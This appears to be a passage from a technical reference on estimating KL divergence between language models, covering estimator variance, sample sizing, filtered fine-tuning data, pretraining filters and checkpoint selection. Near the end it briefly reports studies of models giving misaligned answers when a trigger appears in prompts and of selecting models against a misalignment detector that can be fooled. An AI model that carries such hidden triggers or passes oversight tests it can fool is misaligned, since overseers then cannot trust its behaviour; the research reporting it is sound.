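In the two-token version of the yes/no example, the models agree after "yes" and differ again in the same way after "no". The sequence KL is 0.405 nats. For a single text, k1 is 0.588, −1.022 or −3.219, with a standard deviation of 0.587. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is 0.368 if the first token was "yes" and 0.736 if it was "no", with a standard deviation of 0.110. k1 would need 28 samples to match the precision of one Rao-Blackwellized sample.

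The Rao-Blackwellized estimator helps most when much of the KL comes from behaviour that rarely appears in the samples. In the previous section's example, reinforcement learning made a rare behaviour appear once in a thousand outputs, for a stage KL of 0.020 nats. A hundred sampled outputs would miss the behaviour 90% of the time, and k1 would then be slightly negative. If the first token determines whether the behaviour occurs, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.020 from any single sample, because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that weren't drawn. The advantage is smaller if the behaviour only emerges after fifty ordinary-looking tokens.

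To produce one next-token distribution, the model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary with a weighted sum of its internal features (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Computing dₙ adds only a few operations per token of the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues therefore put the total running time in the same order as k1's, although k1 needs only one number per position from each model.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so storing every next-token distribution for two million 50-token texts would take about 20 terabytes per model. Measuring a KL doesn't require storing them, because dₙ can be computed at each position and the distributions then discarded. Memory is a bigger problem in training, where *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory needed for the full sum as prohibitive. The paper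 sums over only the k most probable tokens and reports that the result closely tracks the exact version. For measurement, a safe variant lumps all the remaining tokens into a single category, which cannot overestimate dₙ, by the data-processing inequality.

### What the two GPT-2 experiments found

Amini and colleagues estimated a KL of 6.76 nats. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, trained their own sentiment model by the same recipe and got 6.69, also using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The two teams share two members, so the second result is not a fully independent check. The standard deviations below are for one sample per prompt.

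| Estimator | Mean, Amini and colleagues | Standard deviation | Mean, Re and colleagues | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (Monte Carlo) | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| k3, fitted coefficient | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.36 | 11.44 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized, fitted coefficient | – | – | 6.69 | 1.90 |

The estimators rank the same way in both experiments, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 20. This is probably because Amini and colleagues' 0.16 is the error of an average over 512 prompts, while 3.32 is the spread of single outputs on a typical prompt. They present their figures as aggregated over prompts. If each repetition takes one sample from every prompt and averages the 512 results, the standard deviation shrinks by the square root of 512, which is 22.6. Dividing 3.32 by 22.6 gives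 0.15, close to their 0.16, and dividing 2.05 gives 0.09, against their 0.11. Small differences are expected because the two models were trained separately. Anyone who planned a measurement using 0.16 as the spread of a single output would draw several hundred times too few samples.

The same conversion fails for k3. Dividing 35.67 by 22.6 gives 1.58, well below 2.54. The tails are so heavy that a few outputs determine the measured standard deviation, so two experiments may not agree even roughly.

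The mean of k3 is 0.48 nats too low in one experiment and 0.22 nats too low in the other. Since k3 minus k1 is r − 1, these gaps imply that r averaged 0.52 and 0.78 over the samples, when its true average is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability in computing r. That may be part of the cause, but samples that missed the rare texts with very large r would produce the same shortfall even with exact arithmetic. Whatever the cause, a k3 estimate for whole texts is unreliable if the average of r is far from 1.

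"Fitted coefficient" means multiplying the correction by a number chosen to minimize the variance, instead of by 1. For k3 the best multiplier is [KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P)] divided by the variance of r. In the normal example at 6.69 nats this is 0.00002, so it is best to apply almost none of the correction. This agrees with Amini and colleagues' result, where fitting brought k3 back to the figures for k1. In the rerun the fitted version was still more than three times as noisy as k1, even though an optimal multiplier can't increase the noise above k1's. The samples used for the fit probably understated the variance of r, which made the multiplier too large.

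Both teams also tried the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct output by its probability under P divided by its probability of appearing in the sample. It performed identically to k1. When nearly every sampled text is unique and very improbable, the weights are almost equal, so the estimate is almost the same as k1's.

### A counterexample to the variance guarantee

In the rerun, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had 38% of the variance of k1. But its variance can be higher than that of k1, as Re and colleagues show with two models over two-letter strings. Their example disproves Amini and colleagues' claim that the variance is provably never higher. That claim also appears in the abstract of the published conference version, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*.

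| String | P | Q | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 1/2 | 1/4 | log 2 |
| bx | 1/2 | 1/4 | log 2 |
| bz | 0 | 1/2 | never drawn |

Every string that P can produce has a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.693 nats, so k1 gives the exact KL divergence from a single sample and has zero variance.

For the first letter, P gives a and b probability 1/2 each, while Q gives them 1/4 and 3/4. The next-letter KL is therefore ½ log 2 + ½ log(2/3) = ½ log(4/3), or 0.144 nats. The KL for the second letter depends on the first letter. After a, both models always write x, so the KL is zero. After b, P always writes x but Q writes it with probability 1/3, so the KL is log 3, or 1.099 nats.

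The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.144 on one string and 1.242 on the other. The average is 0.693, the correct value, but the standard deviation is 0.549, compared with zero for k1.

The token log-ratios show what went wrong. They are 0.693 and 0 for ax, and −0.405 and 1.099 for bx, so the two texts have the same total. Averaging over the first letter replaces both 0.693 and −0.405 with 0.144 but leaves the second values unchanged, so the totals now differ. The Rao–Blackwell theorem holds for each position by itself but not for the sum, whose variance also depends on how the positions vary together. Amini and colleagues overlook this in their proof when they draw a separate copy of the text for each position and later treat the copies as one text.

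This isn't only a curiosity. P is exactly Q with the string bz filtered out, at an acceptance rate of 1/2. Since an exact filter gives every surviving output the same log-ratio, k1 is perfect for it and averaging token by token can only add noise. (k3 fails here in a different way. Outputs that P never produces can't contribute to the average of r, which is 1/2 instead of 1, so k3 is always 0.193, half a nat too low.)

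In general, call N the noise that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator removes, which is k1 − RB. Then

Var(k1) = Var(RB) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(RB, N).

Removing the noise helps unless the covariance is strongly negative. A negative covariance means that the two models' predictions tend to differ more after tokens that tuning made less likely. This is plausible for a sentiment model, because a gloomy word has a negative log-ratio, and after it the tuned model may strongly favour a positive turn while the review model favours more gloom.

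### Fitting the coefficient

Re and colleagues repair the guarantee by treating the noise as a control variate. Their estimator is

k1 − α (k1 − RB),

which is k1 if α = 0 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator if α = 1. It is unbiased for every fixed α, and the best value is

α* = Cov(k1, k1 − RB) / Var(k1 − RB).

With α*, the variance is never higher than that of k1 or RB, since each corresponds to a particular value of α. In the counterexample, k1 is constant, so the covariance is zero, α* = 0, and the estimator reduces to k1. In the two-token yes/no example, α* is 0.85, which cuts the standard deviation from 0.110 to 0.033.

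In practice one has to estimate α* from samples, and estimating the KL from the same samples can introduce bias. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the samples into groups and, for each group, uses a coefficient fitted on the others. This takes little extra computation, because k1 and RB come from the same texts. On the GPT-2 model, this method reduced the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90.

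They use a wider framework to show what better estimators would need. It is based on a potential, which is any function that assigns a number to each prefix, roughly a running guess at the final log-ratio. The potential estimator starts with the guess for the empty prefix. At each position, it adds the average change in the guess over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the guess is just the log-ratio so far, this is the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. The perfect guess would be the log-ratio so far plus the expected KL still to come. The average change would then always be zero, and one sample would give the exact KL.

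Nobody has the perfect guess, because its value for the empty prefix is the KL itself. But the theory shows that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator ignores how the next token changes the KL of the rest of the text, and one could train a small predictor of that remaining KL. Re and colleagues took a similar approach to another task, estimating how often a story-writing model's texts fall in a given range of readability scores, and their learned potentials cut the variance by a median of 12%. For KL, they used only the log-ratio of the text so far, which requires no extra computation.

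### The gain shrinks as the models move apart

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator helps much more for some pairs of models than for others. Re and colleagues tested eight configurations: the GPT-2 pair at two output lengths, one pair from Tülu 3 (an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI), and five pairs from Google's Gemma 2. The Gemma models came from successive rounds of self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which trains a model on comparisons between its own answers. Each configuration used 512 prompts, with 4,000 outputs per prompt for GPT-2 and 100 for the others.

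| Sampled model | Reference model | Variance relative to k1, up to 256 tokens | Outputs k1 needs per Rao-Blackwellized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, tuned for positive reviews | GPT-2, fine-tuned on reviews | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B after SPPO | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B after a later SPPO round | Gemma 2 9B after the round before | 0.06 to 0.11 | 9 to 17 |

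The estimator did best where a single round of training separated the models. Across prompts, it also reduced variance more where the KL was smaller. The table covers only three model families, which differ in much besides their KLs, so it doesn't prove on its own that the size of the KL causes the difference.

The GPT-2 pair is a cleaner comparison because only the text length changes. The variance ratio was 0.38 in the rerun of the original experiment, which apparently used the 50-token limit, and 0.86 at 256 tokens. Longer texts have a larger total KL, and at 256 tokens most of the estimator's advantage had disappeared.

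A rough calculation shows why one should expect this. When two models' next-token distributions are close, the sampled token log-ratio has a variance of about twice the next-token KL. Over a whole text, the noise that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator removes therefore has a variance of about 2K, where K is the total KL. Its estimates still vary because the models disagree more on the prefixes of some texts than others. Suppose the total of the next-token KLs has a standard deviation across texts of 30% of its average. Its variance is then 0.09K², which grows faster with K than the variance removed. Ignoring the covariance between the two parts, the estimator's variance would be 2% of k1's at half a nat, 23% at 6.69 nats and 82% at 100 nats.

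The end-to-end KL is at the far end of this range. A deployed chat model is further from its pretrained base than Tülu 3's preference-trained version is from its fine-tuned one, and its answers are often longer than 256 tokens. None of the eight configurations uses a pretrained base model as its reference, so none measures the gain directly, but I wouldn't plan on more than the 14 to 23% reduction in the first two rows.

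Plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance on 63 of the 4,096 prompts (1.5%). All 63 were Tülu 3 prompts, since the figure for Tülu 3 alone, 12.3% of 512 prompts, is also 63. Some of these results may be chance, because with 100 outputs per prompt the measured variance ratio can land above 1 when the true ratio is slightly below it. The median ratio on the 63 prompts was 1.134, and fitting the coefficient lowered it to 0.974. Re and colleagues take these prompts as evidence that the guarantee fails in real models. However, the proof that it can fail comes from the two-string example, and the practical loss from ignoring the failure looks small.

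All of these estimators need probabilities from both models. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs complete next-token distributions, so it can't be used if the final system selects among several answers or returns only text. The eight configurations sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, so the sampled distribution was exactly the one the network computes.

### How many prompts and how many samples

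Suppose the aim is an average KL over some population of prompts, such as the requests that a chat service receives. There are then two sources of error. Outputs differ within a prompt, with standard deviation σ, and the KL itself differs between prompts, with standard deviation τ. With J randomly chosen prompts and M outputs for each, the variance of the estimated average is

τ²/J + σ²/(J × M).

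More outputs per prompt shrink only the second term. Choosing a better estimator also shrinks only the second term.

For the GPT-2 model, σ is 3.32 nats with k1 and 2.05 with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. We can tell that these figures exclude differences between prompts because they fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outputs per prompt. For k1, Re and colleagues give 3.32, 1.49 and 1.05 for one, five and ten outputs. We assume, purely for illustration, that τ is 3 nats, and aim for a standard error of 0.1 nats, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.2.

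| Outputs per prompt | Prompts needed, k1 | Total outputs, k1 | Prompts needed, Rao-Blackwellized | Total outputs, Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,003 | 2,003 | 1,321 | 1,321 |
| 10 | 1,011 | 10,110 | 943 | 9,430 |
| 4,000 | 901 | 3.6 million | 901 | 3.6 million |

If prompts are free, drawing one output from each is most efficient. If they are scarce or expensive, the best number of outputs per prompt is σ/τ times the square root of the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of an output. With these values of σ and τ, if a prompt costs as much as 25 outputs, the best number is five or six. Drawing at least two outputs per prompt also lets us estimate σ and τ separately.

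Sampling 4,000 outputs per prompt made sense in the two experiments because they were measuring the estimators' variance on given prompts. Most of those outputs would be wasted in estimating an average over new prompts. With 512 prompts and τ = 3, the standard error of that average is 0.133 nats, and sampling more outputs per prompt cannot reduce it. Treating all two million outputs as independent would give a standard error of 0.003 nats, which is about 42 times too small.

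Averaging the outputs for each prompt first avoids that mistake. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the J prompt averages divided by the square root of J. It includes both sources of error and works for any of the unbiased estimators. If the question is only about a fixed list of prompts, such as a benchmark, the τ term drops out and the error comes from σ alone. The τ term also mostly drops out when comparing two systems on the same prompts, if we take the difference for each prompt before averaging and the systems' KLs vary together across prompts.

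In an end-to-end measurement of a hypothetical system with an average KL of 100 nats, a σ of 40 and a τ of 60, k1 would need 208 prompts with one output each to reach a standard error of 5 nats. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator would need 200 if it reduced σ² to 0.86 times its k1 value, as it did for GPT-2 at 256 tokens. At a KL this large, the choice between these two unbiased estimators hardly matters, and k3 on whole texts is still unusable.

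The formula is reliable only if the sample includes the prompts that contribute most to the average. In the earlier example, where the divergence is 1,000 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, a sample of 208 prompts would have a 12% chance of including none of the prompts with nonzero divergence. The estimate and its standard error would then both be zero.

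## Filtered training data and selections that leave no probabilities

The estimators in the GPT-2 case all start from the probabilities that two networks assign to a text. Some pipeline steps don't produce these probabilities, such as discarding training examples that fail a test, cleaning a web corpus before pretraining, rewriting a prompt by hand, or releasing the fourth checkpoint instead of the fifth. Filters are the easiest of these steps to handle, because counting can replace the probabilities.

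### Counting what a filter keeps

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples outputs from a model, keeps those that pass a check, and fine-tunes the model on them. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) prepared a coding agent this way in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of 7,249 programming tasks and kept the 6,548 runs whose code passed the task's tests, an acceptance rate of 9.0%.

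Let Q be the sampled model and a its acceptance rate on one prompt. The filter raises the probability of each passing output y from Q(y) to Q(y)/a. As in the toy pipeline, every passing output therefore has the same log-ratio, log(1/a), so the KL is also log(1/a). This is log 20, or 3.0 nats, at an acceptance rate of 5%, and 2.4 nats at Golubev and colleagues' rate of 9.0%.

The formula holds for any check that judges each output by itself. It also holds if the developer keeps only the first passing output from several draws, because that is still a random draw from the passing ones. It fails if the developer ranks the completions with a reward model and keeps the top ones, as in the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Whether an output is kept then depends on the other outputs, as in best-of-n sampling. The textbook also warns that the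 literature documents the details of these recipes poorly, so published acceptance rates are rare.

The event bound from the first section, with p = 1, gives a KL of at least log(1/a) for any system whose outputs always pass. The exact filter attains this minimum. *STaR* (2022) uses an early version of the recipe for reasoning problems, but when the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. Those texts come from a different prompt, so they don't follow the filtered distribution. If they all pass the check, log(1/a) is a lower bound on their divergence, and the true figure could be much higher.

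### One rate per prompt

End-to-end KL is an average over prompts, and each prompt has its own acceptance rate. Suppose half the prompts have a rate of 50% and half a rate of 1%. The filter's KL is 0.69 nats on the first kind and 4.61 on the second, for a mean of 2.65. Pooling all the samples instead gives an acceptance rate of 25.5% and a KL of log(1/0.255) = 1.37 nats, about half the correct figure.

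| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Mean KL over the original prompts | 2.65 |
| KL from the pooled acceptance rate | 1.37 |
| Mean KL over the kept examples | 0.77 |

The pooled figure of 1.37 nats measures a different quantity, the exact divergence between kept and sampled pairs of prompt and output. About 98% of the kept pairs come from the easy prompts, and this change in the mix of prompts accounts for 0.60 nats. The other 0.77 nats is the divergence between kept and sampled outputs given their prompts, averaged over the kept pairs, few of which come from hard prompts.

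Pooling can only lower the result, since the average of log(1/a) is never below log(1/average a). The 2.4 nats for Golubev and colleagues' filter is therefore a minimum, and their other results suggest that the per-task mean is much higher. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks, the starting model succeeded in 11.4% of attempts. If every task had that success rate, ten attempts per task would solve 70% of the tasks. Ten attempts solved 31%, so the successes come mostly from a minority of tasks, and the acceptance rate on many of the others must be tiny.

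### Prompts where nothing passes

If a prompt's acceptance rate is exactly zero, no filtered distribution exists for it. The recipe produces no training data there, and the trained model answers from what it learned elsewhere. But a prompt with no passes in a sample may still have an acceptance rate above zero. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, note that no success in 128 draws only puts the rate below 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding KL is at least 3.8 nats, with no upper limit. When they evaluated the same untrained Qwen3-8B a second time, it solved 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, solving each exactly once.

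Estimating log(1/a) from a fixed number of draws is awkward even when a few pass. If m of M draws pass, the obvious estimate log(M/m) is infinite whenever m is zero. A common repair is log[(M + 1)/(m + 1)], but with ten draws and a true rate of 1% it averages 2.33 nats instead of 4.61. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, show that every estimator with a fixed number of draws has some bias. They recommend drawing until the first pass instead. If that happens at draw K, the estimate is

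1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or zero if the first draw passes. A first pass at the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats.

This estimate is unbiased. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − a)ᵏ. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the sum of (1 − a)ᵏ/k over all k, which is the power series for log(1/a).

The variance never exceeds π²/6, so a single estimate has a standard deviation of at most 1.28 nats, however rare passes are. Across 512 prompts, this contributes less than 0.06 nats to the standard error. The sampler needs 1/a draws on average, where a is the prompt's pass rate, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate takes an average of 100 draws. If no output can pass for a prompt, the sampler never stops.

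A cap on the number of draws solves that. If the first M draws all fail, one can stop and record 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The expected value of the estimate is then the sum of the first M terms of the series. Because the missing terms are all positive, this expected value is a usable lower bound, even for prompts where practically every draw fails.

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which trains a model to reorder lists of recommended items, has the numbers for such a bound. The model answered each of 6,000 prompts eight times, and at least one answer passed on only 1,940 of them (32.33%). Each of the other 4,060 prompts contributes 1 + … + 1/8 = 2.72 nats. Even if every remaining prompt contributed nothing, the mean over all 6,000 would be 1.84 nats. A mean over only the prompts that produced training data would leave out the two thirds where the filter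 is harshest. (The samples used truncated next-token distributions, so this divergence is from the truncated sampler.)

### The trained model is not the filtered distribution

Developers deploy a network trained on a finite sample from the filtered distribution, not the distribution itself. That network's KL divergence from the starting model can be much smaller or much larger than log(1/a).

Golubev and colleagues' agent stayed closer to its starting model in success rate than an exact filter would, since an exact filter would pass every time. After one pass of training on the 6,548 runs, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. By the event bound, that rise requires a KL of only 0.034 nats from the starting model, while an exact filter with a pooled acceptance rate of 11.4% would have a KL of at least 2.2 nats. The success rate and acceptance rate don't determine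 the agent's actual KL, which may be far above 0.034 nats because training also changed its formatting and style.

The opposite error occurs when a model is trained too long on too little data. If a recipe keeps one answer per prompt and the model memorizes it over several epochs, the model returns that answer every time. Its KL on the prompt is then log(1/Q(y)). For a 300-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token under the starting model, that is 150 nats, although the KL from filtering alone may be only two or three.

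The training objective explains why such different outcomes are possible. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on kept samples minimizes the cross-entropy between the filtered distribution and the model, and gives STaR and its successors ReST and ReST-EM as examples. Cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by KL(filtered || trained), so the loss is high when the model misses outputs that the filter keeps, but rises very little when the model adds a small share of other outputs. Suppose a trained model matches the filtered distribution in 99% of its outputs and writes junk in the other 1%, where the log-ratio between the trained and starting models is 1,000 nats. The loss rises by 0.01 nats, while the KL from the starting model rises by about 10.

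A filter can never lower the pass rate on any prompt, but a model trained on the filtered samples can also generalize in ways that do. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own correct solutions, then tested it on 1,163 mathematics problems of middling difficulty. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had solved before, compared with a median of 8 for an untrained model in the same evaluations. They also trained three copies with a different filter, the model's own majority vote, changing only the random seed. The first round kept 250, 251 and 251 examples, and accuracy on competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Evidently, training runs that keep nearly the same number of examples can still produce different models.

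The way developers generate the samples can matter more than the filter. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model trains for up to five epochs on chains of its own programming solutions, either all of them or only those that pass the tests. On three benchmarks, filtering changed the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by +0.1, −0.6 and +3.2 points. Both versions solved substantially more than the untrained model. The unfiltered version has an acceptance rate of 1, for which the formula gives zero nats, yet its behaviour clearly changed. (Filtering also reduced the number of tasks and training updates, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

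Often the samples come from a model other than the one being trained. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) applies two wording filters to responses from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. The first passes 43% of GPT-4.1's responses and 22% of Qwen's. The second, which checks only for the word "was" and a minimum length, passes 17% of GPT-4.1's and 45% of Qwen's. If Qwen trains on GPT-4.1's responses, none of these four rates gives a divergence from Qwen, because the sampled model and the trained model differ. Qwen's behaviour also differed with the source of the responses. With the second filter, it gave misaligned answers to prompts containing a verbatim trigger 11.5% of the time after training on GPT-4.1's responses, and 2.3% of the time after training on its own.

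Repeated filtering also changes the reference, because each acceptance rate is relative to the model at that moment. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026), the accepted share of outputs, a, rose from about 0.32 to 0.80 while a model was trained to write hardware checks. So log(1/a) fell from 1.14 to 0.22 nats even as the model moved away from its start. If the mix of prompts stayed the same, the event bound shows that the model had moved at least 0.49 nats by the end.

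Some recent recipes have no set of accepted outputs. Standard rejection fine-tuning throws away failed runs, which are most of the runs on hard tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the failed runs, uses a second model to mark the wrong steps, and leaves those steps in the context but out of the loss. This improved the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for the standard method. Golubev and colleagues likewise left out turns that caused formatting errors, so even an infinitely long training run would not have reached the filtered distribution.

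In all these cases, the KL has to be estimated from the log-ratios of the trained model's own outputs, as for GPT-2. The base model for Golubev and colleagues' agent would be the pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, because the model they sampled from had already been instruction-tuned.

### Filtered pretraining text and the missing base model

This reference defines end-to-end KL as starting from the pretrained model, so a filter on pretraining data contributes nothing to it, because the filter acts before that model exists. Including the filter requires a different base, the model that the same developer would have obtained from the unfiltered text. That base is usually counterfactual because nobody trained it.

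The divergence between the filtered and unfiltered corpora is easy to compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | log(1/share), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% | 0.69 |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 0.79 |
| English only | 28.2% | 1.27 |
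| RefinedWeb (heuristic rules) | 13% | 2.04 |
| DCLM-Baseline (also quality and duplicates) | 2.1% | 3.86 |

The last column is a divergence per document, if one picks documents in proportion to their length. The bottom row is approximate because removing duplicates depends on what else is in the corpus. The column doesn't measure the divergence between two models' answers, because one can treat a model's distribution as that of its training data only by assuming infinite capacity. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) makes this assumption to interpret a model's loss as a KL divergence between datasets.

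If the models were ideal, the KL after a prompt x would be log(1/a(x)), where a(x) is the share of the corpus's continuations of x that the filter keeps. Because a(x) depends on the prompt, the share kept across the whole corpus would give the wrong KL even then. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents with vocabulary related to biological weapons, which were 8.42% of the pretraining set. The corpus-wide share gives log(1/0.9158), or about 0.09 nats. For a question about cooking, a(x) would be close to 1 and the KL close to zero. For a question about engineering a virus, a(x) could be close to zero and the KL much larger than 0.09 nats.

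One could measure the divergence between real models, rather than ideal ones, by training a second model on the unfiltered text with the same architecture, tokenizer and training settings, then sampling from the filtered model and scoring its outputs under both. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released such pairs, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens each, so anyone can make this measurement. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, with no observed loss elsewhere. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on unfiltered text behaved worse on a test of misalignment than one trained without text about AI. Adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI, about 1% of the tokens, had a much larger effect than filtering, but added text has no acceptance rate from which to compute a divergence.

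These pairs make the base model less hypothetical, but even their unfiltered models weren't trained on the raw web. O'Brien and colleagues trained their "unfiltered" model on a version of the DCLM dataset, and Mohri and colleagues report that the standard version keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl. Most of the filtering therefore happened before the experiment began.

Matched models can be trained on the same number of tokens or for the same number of passes over their data. O'Brien and colleagues matched the tokens, and because their filter removed only 8% of the text, the filtered model saw slightly more than one pass of its data. When a filter keeps only 2.1%, a filtered model with the same raw text has to repeat every document 48 times or train on a forty-eighth as many tokens. The ranking of the models in Mohri and colleagues' experiments depended on this choice. Filtered text gave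 better predictions with little computation, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in size and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. A small pair may therefore understate the divergence of a large one.

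Training itself also adds noise. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimate the KL between 410-million-parameter models that differ only in their random seed at about 0.1 bits per byte, or roughly 67 nats per text for texts averaging 972 bytes. The median KL between base models and their fine-tuned versions was only four times as large. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the paper approximates KL by half the variance of the log-ratio over a fixed set of texts, not over a model's samples. Still, a filter's effect of a few nats would be too small to detect against a difference of that size.

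Seed noise is also largest on rare words, including the kind that filters tend to target, such as the names of pathogens. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agree well on frequent words but differ more on rare ones at the end of training than at the start. Larger models did grow closer together late in training, so seed noise may be a smaller problem for pairs at the scale that developers deploy.

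Sharing a seed is of limited help. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small GPT-2 models that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200, then replaced one row of text in a batch of 256. By the end, the weights of the paired models were 44% as far apart as those of models with different seeds, though their predictions stayed much closer. That closeness depended on deterministic training and a single changed row, whereas a filter that removes 8% of documents changes practically every batch from the first step. A practical alternative is to train models with and without the filter on several seeds, and check whether a filtered and an unfiltered model differ by more than two unfiltered ones do.

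### Edits, prompts and checkpoints

People also shape a system through choices that have no sampling distribution. If an editor corrects the answers before users see them, the edited answers are samples whose probabilities nobody can write down, much like the output of a closed service. The data-processing inequality doesn't help, because it compares two systems whose outputs go through the same editor, and the base model's outputs aren't edited. If the corrections are used as training examples instead, the problem goes away, because the trained network assigns probabilities to its answers.

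Hand-written prompts and checkpoints are also easier to account for than they look. Once a developer has settled on a system prompt, the model with that prompt gives every answer a probability. One scores the answers with the prompt under the deployed model and without it under the base model. A chosen checkpoint also gives every answer a probability, so its answers can be scored in the same way. Choosing the prompt or checkpoint adds no separate term to the end-to-end KL, which depends only on the system selected.

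Even so, it can be useful to know how much the choosing could have done. Suppose the developer had k candidate systems P₁ to P_k, and let M be their equal mixture, which picks one at random for every answer. Then

M(y) = [P₁(y) + … + P_k(y)]/k ≥ P_i(y)/k

for every candidate i, because the other terms can't be negative. So P_i(y)/M(y) is at most k, no log-ratio exceeds log k, and KL(P_i||M) ≤ log k. The argument never uses the reason for the choice, so it covers a benchmark score, a hunch or a coin toss. The bound is exact when no two candidates can produce the same output.

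Such selection is common. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few AI companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The winner's KL divergence from an equal mixture of all 20 is at most log 20 = 3.0 nats.

When the total is split at the mixture M, as the toy pipeline's total was split at its last scored model, log k limits only KL(P_i||M). It does not bound the divergence from the base model Q, because M can itself be arbitrarily far from Q. The mean of KL(P_i||Q) over the candidates equals KL(M||Q) plus the mean of KL(P_i||M), which is at most log k. KL(M||Q) is therefore at least the candidates' mean divergence from Q minus log k. If 20 fine-tuned variants average 100 nats from the base model, their mixture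 is at least 97 nats from it. To bound the divergence from Q, one would need an upper bound on log(M/Q), to which log k could be added.

Counting k is harder when later candidates depend on earlier results. A developer who tries 20 prompts and then 20 rewrites of the winner has tested 40 prompts, but the rewrites would have been different if another prompt had won. A mixture that doesn't depend on the results has to include every prompt the search could have selected, which is up to 400 prompts, or ln 400 ≈ 6.0 nats.

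An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, describes selection with no limit on the number of candidates. A developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, of which 10% work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks ideas at random and trains a model with each until one passes. Overall, 18% of models pass and half of those are aligned, so selection raises the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%.

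This is rejection sampling with whole models in place of outputs, at an acceptance rate of 0.18. The selected model is log(1/0.18) = 1.7 nats from a random draw, and nothing it does can be more than 5.6 times as likely as under a randomly chosen idea, even if the test is easy to fool. One commenter objected that real alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together, which would leave less for the test to select and might remove the benefit, but the cap would still hold. If the developer instead trains against the test, no such cap applies, and the post's guess is that the chance of alignment would stay near 10%.

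## Tülu 3: an open chat model measured from its pretrained base

The GPT-2 measurements started from a model that had already been fine-tuned. For Tülu 3 8B, one can start from the pretrained base, because the checkpoint from every training stage is public. The Allen Institute for AI took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned it on example conversations, trained it on preferences with DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Anyone can download all four models and compute the probability each one assigns to a text.

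### Which models the training stages compare

| Stage | Starting model | Reference model during training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | none |
| DPO | fine-tuned checkpoint | fine-tuned checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | DPO checkpoint | DPO checkpoint |

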